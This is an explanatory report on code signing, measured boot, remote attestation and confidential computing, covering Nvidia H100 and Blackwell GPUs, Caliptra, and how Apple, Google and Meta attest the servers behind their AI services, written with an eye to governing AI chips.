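# Hardware attestation and code signing for controlling compute workloads, and their costs

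## What do code signing, remote attestation and trusted execution environments each do?

Code signing, remote attestation and trusted execution environments are security techniques that let one party control, check or protect the software on a computer, even one that someone else holds. All three are in everyday use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists some familiar uses of hardware-based security. Apple's iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many video games rely on a security chip in the player's machine to stop cheating. The paper considers whether similar mechanisms could govern the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI systems, a question that also interests many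 policymakers.

Code signing, remote attestation and trusted execution environments do different jobs, though products often combine them. With code signing, an approver attaches a cryptographic signature to a piece of software, and a device will not run software without a valid signature. With remote attestation, a device sends a distant party a signed statement of what it loaded, but it can still run anything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates what is inside it, so the machine's operator can neither read it nor alter it unnoticed. A device can have any one of these without the others. A phone may block every unsigned program without reporting to anyone, and a server with working attestation may load malware and accurately report that it did.

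### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. When a machine hashes software or configuration as it loads, the result is called a measurement. A measurement identifies what was loaded, provided that nobody can produce two files with the same hash. That is a mathematical assumption, and it can weaken. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes how this happened to SHA-1, a once-standard hash function with a 20-byte output. Finding two messages with the same SHA-1 hash was supposed to take at least 2^80 attempts. An attack from 2005 cut that to 2^69, and by 2013 estimates were about 2^61.5, hundreds of thousands of times fewer than the design goal.

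Digital signatures use a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. To sign a program, the signer hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that signature against the program. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file and that nobody has changed it since. The file could still be unsafe or do something other than what its name suggests.

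The checker still needs to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given company or device. Certificates form chains that start from a root key, which the checker has chosen to trust without further proof. For example, a chip maker's root key might sign a certificate for a product line, whose key signs a certificate for one particular chip. The checker stores only the root public key and verifies each certificate's signature with the key above it. It should also check whether the issuer has revoked any certificate in the chain, for instance because a private key leaked.

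### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small program fixed in the hardware loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage has full control of the machine before the next one loads, so a corrupted early stage can feed false information to every later stage. The checks therefore have to begin from a root of trust, a fixed part of the hardware that later software cannot change. To check signatures, this part must hold the first instructions the computer runs and the approver's public key. A chip that also reports on itself needs its own secret key to sign the reports. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification, defines a root of trust as a component that must behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected".

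Secure boot applies code signing to the boot sequence, so that each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid. The US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes the version on ordinary PCs. The firmware holds an allow list and a deny list of certificates and hashes. It first blocks any program that matches the deny list, then runs only those that match the allow list. "Key exchange keys" authorise changes to the lists, and a single "platform key" authorises changes to the key exchange keys. Some machines skip part of the checking to start faster.

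Measured boot follows the same stages but blocks nothing. Each stage hashes the next, records the hash and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. The record is usually stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate security chip or a protected part of the main processor. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) calls a TPM "an observer by design", so some other program or party has to read the record and act on it. The Trusted Computing Group holds as a principle that a machine may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately.

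Osborn and Challener rate measured boot as much more comprehensive than secure boot. The NSA treats them as complements, which seems the better view because each can do something the other can't. Secure boot can stop a bad program but cannot prove to an outsider that it is switched on and working. When the BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, affected machines still indicated that secure boot was active and enforcing, according to the NSA, even though they had lost access to both of its lists from the bootloader onwards. A TPM can supply part of the missing evidence, because one of its registers records secure boot's keys and lists, and a remote party can request a signed copy of that register.

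### How one register can record a whole boot

A TPM has little memory, yet it has to record any number of measurements in a way that later software cannot undo. It does this with Platform Configuration Registers, each the size of a single hash. Software cannot write to such a register directly. It can only ask the TPM to "extend" it, which means:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

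If a boot measures the firmware (m1), the bootloader (m2) and the kernel (m3) in that order, a register that starts at zero ends with the value hash(hash(hash(0, m1), m2), m3), where the comma means "followed by". The final value depends on every measurement, so a change to any of them changes it.

For example, suppose that measurements and register values have two digits, and let the "hash" of a number be its remainder after division by 97. The table gives the register's value after each stage, first for the normal boot and then for one with an altered bootloader, whose measurement is 18 instead of 17.

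| Stage | Normal measurement | Register | Altered measurement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 00 | none | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 43 | 18 | 44 |
| Kernel | 63 | 95 | 63 | 01 |

In the normal boot, 41 followed by 17 makes 4117, which leaves a remainder of 43; then 43 followed by 63 makes 4363, which leaves 95. With the altered bootloader, the register ends at 01 instead of 95, even though the kernel is the same. The result also depends on the order of the measurements, so recording the same three with the kernel before the bootloader would give 90.

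The toy has one defect that a real hash function must not have. An attacker who saw 01 in the register could extend it once more with 92, and since 192 leaves a remainder of 95, the register would look normal again. With a sound hash function, nobody can work backwards to find such a number. *Platform Configuration Registers*, a chapter of Arthur and Challener's guide to the TPM, describes the update as one-way in this sense, meaning that measurements cannot be removed once they have been added.

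The firmware records the bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs, so a malicious bootloader can't prevent its own hash from being recorded. It could then record a false measurement for the kernel, but the register would already reflect the malicious bootloader's hash. Osborn and Challener want the very first code to be completely write-protected because nothing measures it before it runs. If an attacker could replace that code, the replacement could send the TPM the entire sequence of known good values.

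### One attestation exchange, step by step

Remote attestation sends these measurements to someone outside the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the usual terms and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9334. The device being examined, called the Attester, sends Evidence to a Verifier. The Verifier appraises the Evidence and issues an Attestation Result, which a Relying Party uses to make a decision, such as whether to let the device onto a network. The Verifier relies on an Endorser, which vouches that the device can produce trustworthy Evidence, and a Reference Value Provider, which supplies the measurements of known software. The manufacturer often fills both of these roles. A Verifier Owner and a Relying Party Owner write the policies that the Verifier and the Relying Party apply.

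One of the uses that Birkholz and colleagues describe is protecting a machine-learning model. A company has placed an encrypted model on a device and will release the decryption key only if the device is running approved software. With a TPM in the device, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The Verifier picks a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the device.
2. The TPM hashes its register values together with the nonce and signs the hash with a private attestation key. The result is a "quote".
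3. The device returns the quote, a log of the individual measurements, and the certificates for its attestation key.
4. The Verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that the signature is valid. It follows the certificates up to a manufacturer it trusts and checks that nobody has revoked them.
5. The Verifier recomputes the registers from the log. If the answer matches the quote, the log is accurate, and the Verifier can compare each entry with its reference values and with any list of withdrawn software.
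6. The Verifier signs an Attestation Result, and the company's server releases the key or withholds it.

The nonce prevents the device from replaying an old quote, recorded when its software was in order. But it shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the device may have taken the measurements long before it signed them, and that its state may change immediately afterwards. A matching hash identifies which program the machine loaded but doesn't describe how that program will behave.

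The whole exchange depends on the attestation key. The Trusted Computing Group restricts this key to signing hashes that the TPM itself has computed. Each genuine TPM report also begins with a fixed four-byte header, and the TPM will not use the key to sign outside data that begins the same way, so software on the machine cannot compose a false quote and have it signed. Somebody who extracted the key from the chip, however, could forge Evidence. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses, the people who might do this include the device's own user or owner.

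In step 5, the Verifier can judge software by its exact hash or by who signed it. Using hashes requires a list of every acceptable version, while using signers requires a much shorter list but accepts anything the signer ever approved. Because reputable suppliers sometimes ship code with security holes, the Trusted Computing Group says it is often necessary to record both the hash and the signer, so that a Verifier can trust a supplier in general and still reject one faulty release. In 2024 the NSA found that few vendors published the hashes a Verifier would need to interpret a TPM's registers, whereas signatures and revocations for secure boot were widely available and quick to update.

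### Trusted execution environments

The attestation described so far does not stop an operator with full control of a machine from loading approved software, waiting for the machine to send its quote, and then altering the program in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this by keeping the operator from reading or changing the program while it runs. The processor encrypts the protected memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives. It also signs a statement of what it loaded there, so a remote user can confirm that it is the right program before sending it any secrets.

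*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) compares the main designs for trusted execution environments on central processors (CPUs). The designs fall into two families, according to how much software runs inside the environment.

Intel SGX protects part of a single application in an area called an enclave. Developers have to modify their code, and sometimes redesign the application, to use an enclave. This extra work is one reason most cloud customers never adopted SGX.

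AMD SEV instead protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing applications run inside it unchanged. The first version, on AMD's first generation of EPYC server processors, encrypted only memory, and researchers found ways to extract data and inject code. AMD then added SEV-ES, a version that also encrypts the processor's registers.

AMD SEV-SNP, the next version, adds protection against tampering with memory contents. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, manages the encryption keys and produces the attestation reports.

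Intel TDX also protects whole virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains. It uses a new CPU operating mode rather than a separate security processor. In this mode, trusted Intel software called the TDX module mediates between each trust domain and the host. Intel made TDX generally available with its fifth-generation Xeon server processors.

A virtual machine protected in either of these last two ways is a confidential virtual machine. The design assumes that the host's operating system, boot firmware and attached devices may be hostile. Misono and colleagues place side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing, and some physical attacks on memory outside its scope. The guest has to encrypt its own network traffic and stored files, and it must trust its own operating system, which has millions of lines of code. The host can always refuse to run the virtual machine. The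 working assumption is that the host is "benign but vulnerable", which suits a cloud company that wants to keep its customers better than it suits an owner whom somebody else is trying to check.

AI work adds another difficulty because most of the computation happens on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), outside the CPU's protected memory. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that newer accelerators support encrypted links that end inside the confidential virtual machine, which keeps the host out of the path between the two. Nvidia's recent GPUs also have their own signed and measured boot.

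### Who controls the result

These mechanisms can serve different parties, depending on a few decisions people make about how the hardware is used. The same signature check can protect an owner from malware or prevent the owner from running a program of their choice.

On most PCs, the manufacturer sets the platform key and Microsoft decides which boot software gets an accepted signature. The owner can override this, and the NSA publishes instructions for doing so. An owner who cannot replace the keys can run only what the key holder approves. Control goes to whoever has the key, even if nobody intended them to have it. In the PKFail episode, vendors shipped machines with test certificates still installed, and some of the test keys had become public, so attackers could get past secure boot on those machines.

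Whoever chooses the reference values decides which software passes attestation. A company that attests its own laptops writes the list itself. If a chip maker or regulator wrote the list, they could use the same exchange to check whether a customer was running software they approved of. The usefulness of a match also depends on the judgement behind the list. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit, and that an opaque hash is worth little if a government has compelled the cloud provider to deploy a compromised build.

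Attestation has no effect on security if the Verifier only files its results where nobody looks, the Trusted Computing Group observes. It begins to work as enforcement when someone responds to a failed check by withholding something the device needs, such as network access or the key to a model. Mistakes then hurt honest users. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, a Relying Party treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory result, so an unreachable Verifier can shut out a sound machine. Because AI supercomputers need nearly every component working at once, the Trusted Computing Group warns, one bad attestation signal can wrongly condemn hardware worth millions.

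## How does an AI chip prove what firmware it is running?

A GPU contains several small processors that manage it, each running its own firmware (the low-level software that operates a device). On recent Nvidia chips, these processors go through a secure boot and a measured boot, and the GPU then signs the measurements for a verifier to check.

Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU to offer confidential computing. Nvidia publishes only an overview of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, independently worked out many of the details in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They used an H100 in a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors, added logging to the open-source parts of the driver (the software on the CPU that operates the GPU), and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

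### The boot sequence

The H100 starts its processors one after another. An Nvidia engineer gave the order in a thread on the company's developer forum about the chip's root of trust. With the details that Gu and colleagues add, it goes like this:

1. Some boards carry an external root of trust, a separate controller chip made by Microchip. It starts first and checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor (FSP). It also controls the flash memory that holds this firmware and any updates to it.
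2. The FSP starts from code fixed permanently in the GPU and checks its own firmware again. On a board without the external controller, this is the only check.
3. The driver places two firmware images for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the chip, in ordinary memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the image, checks the signature and starts it.
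4. The first image loads the second, checks it in turn and starts it. The GSP is now fully running.
5. The Secure Processor (SEC2), which does much of the security work in CC mode, comes last. The engineer's account has the GSP starting it, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this step because it happens inside the GPU.

In step 3 the FSP copies the images before checking them, which matters because a hostile host could alter the memory they sit in. The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so the check is useful only if the FSP also confirms that the key is Nvidia's. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the contents of the message but not how the FSP confirms the key. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU runs only firmware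 that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware prevents any change to it until the next reset. If so, a measurement taken at boot stays accurate until then.

### Where the attestation key comes from

When Nvidia manufactures an H100, it burns a unique secret, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip. The GPU does not sign its reports with this key. It mixes the fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a separate attestation key:

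attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

A chip running the same firmware gets the same attestation key at every boot, but changing the firmware changes the key. The GPU signs a certificate for the new attestation key with its Device Identity Key, so a verifier can link the attestation key to that chip.

The chip derives a different attestation key after a firmware update, which helps with recovery from security flaws. If a bug in one firmware version let an attacker extract the key, verifiers could stop accepting that key once the chip was updated. Recovery is harder if an attacker extracts the fused secret, because nobody can replace it.

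Nvidia's sources are inconsistent about which processor produces the report. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 company talk in which the FSP handles attestation, and patents in which SEC2 does. The engineer on the forum said that a section of the GSP's firmware signs the messages. Gu and colleagues argue that using the FSP or SEC2 makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. The inconsistency does make the design harder to audit.

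### Checking the report

The verifier can be a program inside the user's confidential virtual machine. It begins with a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs the report | GPU |
| Device identity | This individual GPU | GPU |
| Provisioner | The key that signed the device's certificate | Driver |
| Model | The provisioner's key | Driver |
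| Root | Nvidia's own root key | Driver, then replaced by a local copy |

The replacement in the last row guards against a compromised driver, which could otherwise supply a false root certificate and a complete false chain beneath it. The verifier also uses an online Nvidia service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

If the chain passes, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report has 64 records, each containing the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block of data identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

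The verifier uses those two version numbers to download the matching public reference files from Nvidia. The IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* gives the web service's address and some example entries, including ones for network cards and switches. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root certificate itself. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documentation describes a nonce in the revocation check on these certificates, which prevents anyone from replaying a reply from before a revocation.

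The verifier then compares the records with the values the files allow. If even one does not match, it treats the GPU as not being in the expected state, though the cause may be harmless. For example, Nvidia introduced a repair that permanently disables faulty memory channels by burning fuses. The repaired GPUs worked normally, but the repair changed their measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation failed until the owner updated the driver.

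If everything matches, the user can choose to switch the GPU to its "ready" state, which is required to run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU computing. In the procedure Gu and colleagues describe, whoever controls the confidential virtual machine makes that decision. Nvidia signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and can revoke certificates, but it does not have to approve the job. This suits a customer checking a cloud provider's GPU, but an outside party that wanted to decide which GPUs could start work would need some further means of enforcement.

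### What CC mode changes

Normally, an administrator of the host machine can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. CC mode blocks most of this direct access and encrypts the data that still has to cross PCIe. CC mode is a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset.

After the reset, the driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GSP agree on a shared secret using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which never sends the secret over the connection. They derive 44 session keys from the secret. Six protect communication with the GSP and six protect communication with SEC2. The other 32 are for the eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy engine has one pair of keys for user programs and another for the operating system, with a separate key in each pair for each direction of transfer.

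The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through what Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can access. To send model weights to the GPU, for example, software in the virtual machine encrypts them and puts the encrypted copy in the buffer. A copy engine fetches this copy, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Results return through the same steps in reverse. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so an attacker who resends an old message will trigger an error.

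Data inside the protected region is unencrypted because the GPU has to compute on it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. Access rules protect the data instead. The host cannot read the region, and a compute unit working in it cannot access memory outside it. Existing programs run unchanged, although the extra encryption and copying take time.

CC mode also puts a firewall in front of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with CC mode off and then on.

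| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of those fields returned only errors before. A better measure is the number of fields that returned a value, which fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, still a very large reduction. Nvidia has said that some registers must stay open for managing the GPU, but it does not document what the 1,042 do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it did not test whether a host could write to any of them.

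### What remained exposed or hidden

Gu and colleagues found that CC mode protects most of the data better than the metadata around it. The driver sends commands to the GSP through a queue in shared memory. The commands are encrypted, but the markers showing which command to read next are not. Somebody who controls the host could watch these markers to follow the GPU's activity, or change them to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands. An attacker can find the queue in memory by looking for a page whose first entry is its own address.

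Gu and colleagues also found smaller leaks. They timed 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GSP, and those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing reveals something about a transfer's size. SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so the signal it sends when it has finished wiping a block of memory is unprotected, and a host could tamper with it. The researchers reported all of this to Nvidia. None of it let them read a user's model or data.

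Gu and colleagues could not examine the path that most of that data takes, however, because the parts of CUDA that launch GPU kernels and move users' data are closed-source. They mark the security of those parts as unknown. They could see CUDA fetching the right kinds of keys, but they call their account of how it uses them "reasoned speculation". The firmware of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 is closed too, so they had to infer its workings from the messages passing in and out. When a developer asked about SEC2 and the copy engines in the forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, Nvidia replied, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further."

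A passed check therefore shows an outsider only that the GPU loaded the firmware Nvidia published for that version. Users mostly have to take Nvidia's word for what that firmware does.

### What the measurements leave out

The 64 records cover the VBIOS, the fuses, the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and configuration, but not the user's work. GPU kernels, training data and model weights arrive later as encrypted data, and the GPU does not hash them into its report. An H100 about to train a language model would give the same measurements as one about to simulate the weather if both had the same firmware and settings.

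The report does not cover even the driver, despite the name of one of the reference files. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver. The reply was that the "driver" measurements refer to firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

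Relying on the GPU report alone leaves a serious gap, because the driver holds the session keys and an altered driver could leak them. The CPU's attestation must therefore measure the virtual machine's software, including the driver. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together. The combined result covers much more than either report does separately, but what it shows about the user's program depends on what the virtual machine measured.

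### Newer Nvidia chips

Nvidia added these protections over several generations. It lists encrypted firmware and firmware revocation among the additions in its Turing and Ampere chips, which came before Hopper. Hopper added the root of trust on the GPU and the measured boot. On Ampere, the driver had to manage several start-up stages across SEC2 and the GSP, which Hopper replaced with the single message to the FSP.

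For large AI jobs, Hopper's main weakness is the connection between GPUs. Its "Protected PCIe" mode assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine, and Nvidia says attestation then covers the switches too. But Nvidia chose, for speed, not to encrypt data in this mode as it crosses NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. It can also encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, which would let the GPU reach the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. This requires a compatible CPU and new software, and the software has taken longer than the chips. Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers as of Nvidia's driver release 590. Linux added initial support for the new method in version 6.19, in February 2026.

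*Confidential LLM Inference* says the B100, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts its memory as well as NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only the NVLink encryption, and since they were writing for Nvidia, it seems safer not to count on memory encryption.

Nvidia's current generation is Vera Rubin, which the company says is in full production. Its main system is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and Nvidia treats the whole rack as a single trusted execution environment. The Vera CPU supports confidential computing, which its predecessor, Grace, did not. The rack encrypts the connections between CPUs and GPUs as well as those between GPUs.

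In a technical post updated in March 2026, Nvidia says Vera Rubin customers can verify that the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers "and the running workload" match reference measurements that Nvidia supplies. That would go well beyond the H100's report. Nvidia does not explain in the post how this works, and it is unlikely to have reference measurements for a customer's own program. The claim may refer to software that Nvidia distributes.

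### Other chip makers and Caliptra

Nobody appears to have published a study like Gu and colleagues' for AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for its own data centres. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* called Nvidia's system the only one for accelerators then arriving on a large scale. However, an Nvidia GPU can depend on an AMD processor for its confidential virtual machine.

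All three companies have worked on Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into their own products. Microsoft says it founded Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. The CHIPS Alliance's version 2.0 specification (2025) describes a block that takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and generates its certificates in under 200 milliseconds. The circuit design and firmware are open source, so outsiders can read the kind of steps that Gu and colleagues had to infer on the H100.

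Caliptra derives its keys much as the H100 does, with one stage for each piece of its firmware. It combines a value derived from the fused secret, a hash of the first piece, and the chip's security state, which includes whether debugging is unlocked. The first piece then combines the result with a hash of the next piece. A chip with debugging unlocked therefore has different keys from a locked one, even if the firmware is identical.

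The specification also gives the chip's owner a role that Gu and colleagues do not describe for the H100. Both the vendor and the owner must sign Caliptra's firmware, and the owner's key becomes part of what the chip attests to. Owners can also burn random data into the chip after delivery, which gives it a new identity. Someone who stole the factory secret while the chip was in transit could then no longer use it to impersonate the chip, provided that the owner registered the new identity securely.

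Only the root of trust is open source in Caliptra. A chip maker can still run closed firmware on the rest of the chip, and Caliptra will store and sign that firmware's hashes. The specification lists commitments to use the design in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products, but it does not mention Google's TPUs or AMD's Instinct accelerators. In August 2026 the CHIPS Alliance (2026) announced talks on version 2.2 and on a way for data-centre operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on hardware.

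## How are signing and attestation used across data centres and supercomputers?

Several large technology companies now run these checks on whole fleets of servers. What gets checked depends mostly on who writes the software. Apple approves every program on the servers behind its AI features. Cloud providers and scientific centres let users run their own programs, so they usually check only the machine and its system software.

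### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

An iPhone answers simple AI requests itself and sends harder ones to a server. The server has to decrypt a request before a model can work on it, so someone else might be able to read it there. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a service meant to give users evidence that nobody, including Apple's staff, can read their requests. Its servers use Apple's chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone and Mac operating systems.

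Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how code signing limits these servers to programs on a list that Apple has signed for each machine. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list, and nothing can add to it while the server is running. This rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program generates new machine code as it runs. Log entries can leave the server only if they are of a type that Apple specified in advance. Apple also left out debugging tools and remote shells, which let an administrator type commands into a distant machine, so its engineers have to deal with outages without tools that most data centres rely on.

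Signing alone would tell users nothing about what Apple had approved, so Apple also publishes the measurements of all the code in a public log. Anyone can detect an attempt to remove an entry. A request then goes roughly like this:

1. The user's device asks for servers, and a load balancer that has no information about the user offers it a small group of them.
2. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the releases in the log.
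3. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it. If a server is running unlisted software, it cannot read anything.
4. A server answers the request and deletes the user's data. It also picks new random keys for its data storage at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple. An attacker who broke into one server could not easily steer a chosen person's requests to it, and would see only a small share of all requests.

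The log cannot stop Apple from releasing bad software, but it makes such a release hard to hide. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it in the log, or sooner if an update became available, so devices may use a release for weeks before outsiders can examine it. To help them, Apple offers a version that runs on a Mac, some of the source code, and payments for finding flaws.

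A harder problem is that Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, and writes both the server software and the program on the phone that checks it. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, approves of the secure boot but argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple could, in principle, certify a fake server that reported a measurement listed in the log, and the log would not reveal the fake. Apple guards against this mostly through procedures. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and several teams check the server again on arrival while an outside observer watches. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares the servers. These steps are useful, but users have to trust that they were carried out properly.

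In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device still accepts only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak user data, attestation must now start from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors, which partly addresses Trail of Bits' concern, at least for these servers. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service.

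Apple uses confidential computing to keep out a hostile host, but it also applies its rules on inspection and administrator access to the host's software, partly because of side-channel attacks. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Apple and Google wrote an open-source host system for this purpose. Apple said at the launch that it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview period.

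### Google's own machines

In those data centres, Apple relies on Titan, a security chip that Google designed as a root of trust for its own servers. Titan measures a server's firmware before the firmware runs, and each later stage measures the next, as in any measured boot. Google then uses the measurements to decide which servers may work.

Every server needs a credential, consisting of a private key and a certificate, to identify itself to the others. Google encrypts the credential so that its Titan security chip will unlock it only if the server has booted the firmware and operating system that Google intended. Google Cloud calls this "a form of implicit attestation". Any server that can use its credential must have booted the intended software, so the other servers don't need to read a report. A server that booted the wrong software cannot join its cluster and receives no jobs until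 an automated system repairs it.

Google uses the same method to force updates across its fleet. When somebody finds a flaw in the operating system's kernel, Google releases a corrected version, issues new credentials that unlock only with that version, and revokes the old ones, which removes any server that hasn't updated from the cluster.

Titan's own firmware could have flaws too, so the chip's hardware derives a different key for each firmware version. Firmware can obtain the keys for its own version and all earlier ones, but not for later ones. If version 7 had a serious flaw, for example, Google could issue credentials locked to the version 8 key, and a chip still running version 7 could not open them. Google notes that an attacker who tapped the wires between Titan and the main processor might obtain the unlocked credential, and it is working on a standard defence that uses Caliptra.

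Google uses Titan to control which machines may operate and Binary Authorization for Borg to control which jobs they may run. Borg distributes jobs across Google's clusters, each of which can have tens of thousands of machines. According to Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, the check's main purpose is to stop any employee acting alone, or anyone using a stolen employee account, from running code that reaches user data.

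The check depends on a record of where the code came from. At least one engineer other than the author normally has to approve a change to the source code. A locked-down build system then turns the source into a program and signs a certificate listing the source files, the build settings and the hashes of the results. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks this certificate against a policy for the job's service. By default, both the code and its configuration must have been reviewed, so an engineer cannot change even a command-line setting alone. Only a job that passes can start and receive the credentials it needs to communicate with other services.

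Borg checks running jobs again at least once a day because policies change. If a job fails this later check, Borg only notifies the people responsible for the service. Engineers can override the initial check in an emergency, but they must give a reason, and the system saves a copy of the code and alerts Google's central security team.

*How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than four billion containers (programs packaged with the files they need) a week through Borg. The paper does not say what share runs under the strictest policy. Development jobs and services without sensitive data can have looser policies or none. Google also makes an exception for the "iterative development of machine learning code", which it says does not suit human review before each run. Google uses other controls there but does not describe them. If Google, with one main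 code repository and one build system, found advance approval impractical for machine-learning research, an outside approver would probably find it even harder.

Google's cluster software decides what may run, and Google can rewrite that software whenever it wants, unlike a restriction built into a chip. A signed build record also does not guarantee that people have read all the code, because outside developers' changes to open-source components often don't get the same review as Google's own code.

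### Private AI services at Google and Meta

Google and Meta have built services similar to Apple's, with different arrangements for who does the checking.

Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) describes AMD confidential virtual machines for CPU work and a "hardened" TPU platform on which nobody can open a shell. Binary Authorization restricts which software can run on the servers. Before two servers exchange user data, each checks the other's credentials, which Google issues only to machines whose attestation matches its internal reference values. If the check fails, the servers cannot connect.

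The user's device checks much less of this than an iPhone does. It establishes an attested connection with the first server and relies on Google's internal checks for the servers behind it, including the TPUs. Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs before running the programs, but the public can't inspect the programs from the hashes alone. An outside auditor, NCC Group, has reviewed the system, and in 2025 Google said it planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence.

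According to the 2025 description, the service also discards user data at the end of a session. But Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced persistent memory that works across a user's devices, so the system now has stored data to protect as well.

Meta's Private Processing service lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarise their messages without giving Meta access to them. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the service as running in confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP processors with Nvidia H100 GPUs. The user's device checks the virtual machine's measurements against a log kept by another company, currently Cloudflare, and connects only if they match. The log covers model weights as well as programs, and should be harder for Meta to tamper with than one on its own servers.

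The confidential virtual machine checks the GPU separately as it starts. It compares the H100's signed report with Nvidia's reference values and also requires one of the firmware versions that Meta uses, which is a narrower test than Nvidia's. If either test fails, the virtual machine shuts down. Meta also protects the virtual machine's clock, since a hostile host could otherwise set the time back and make an expired release look current.

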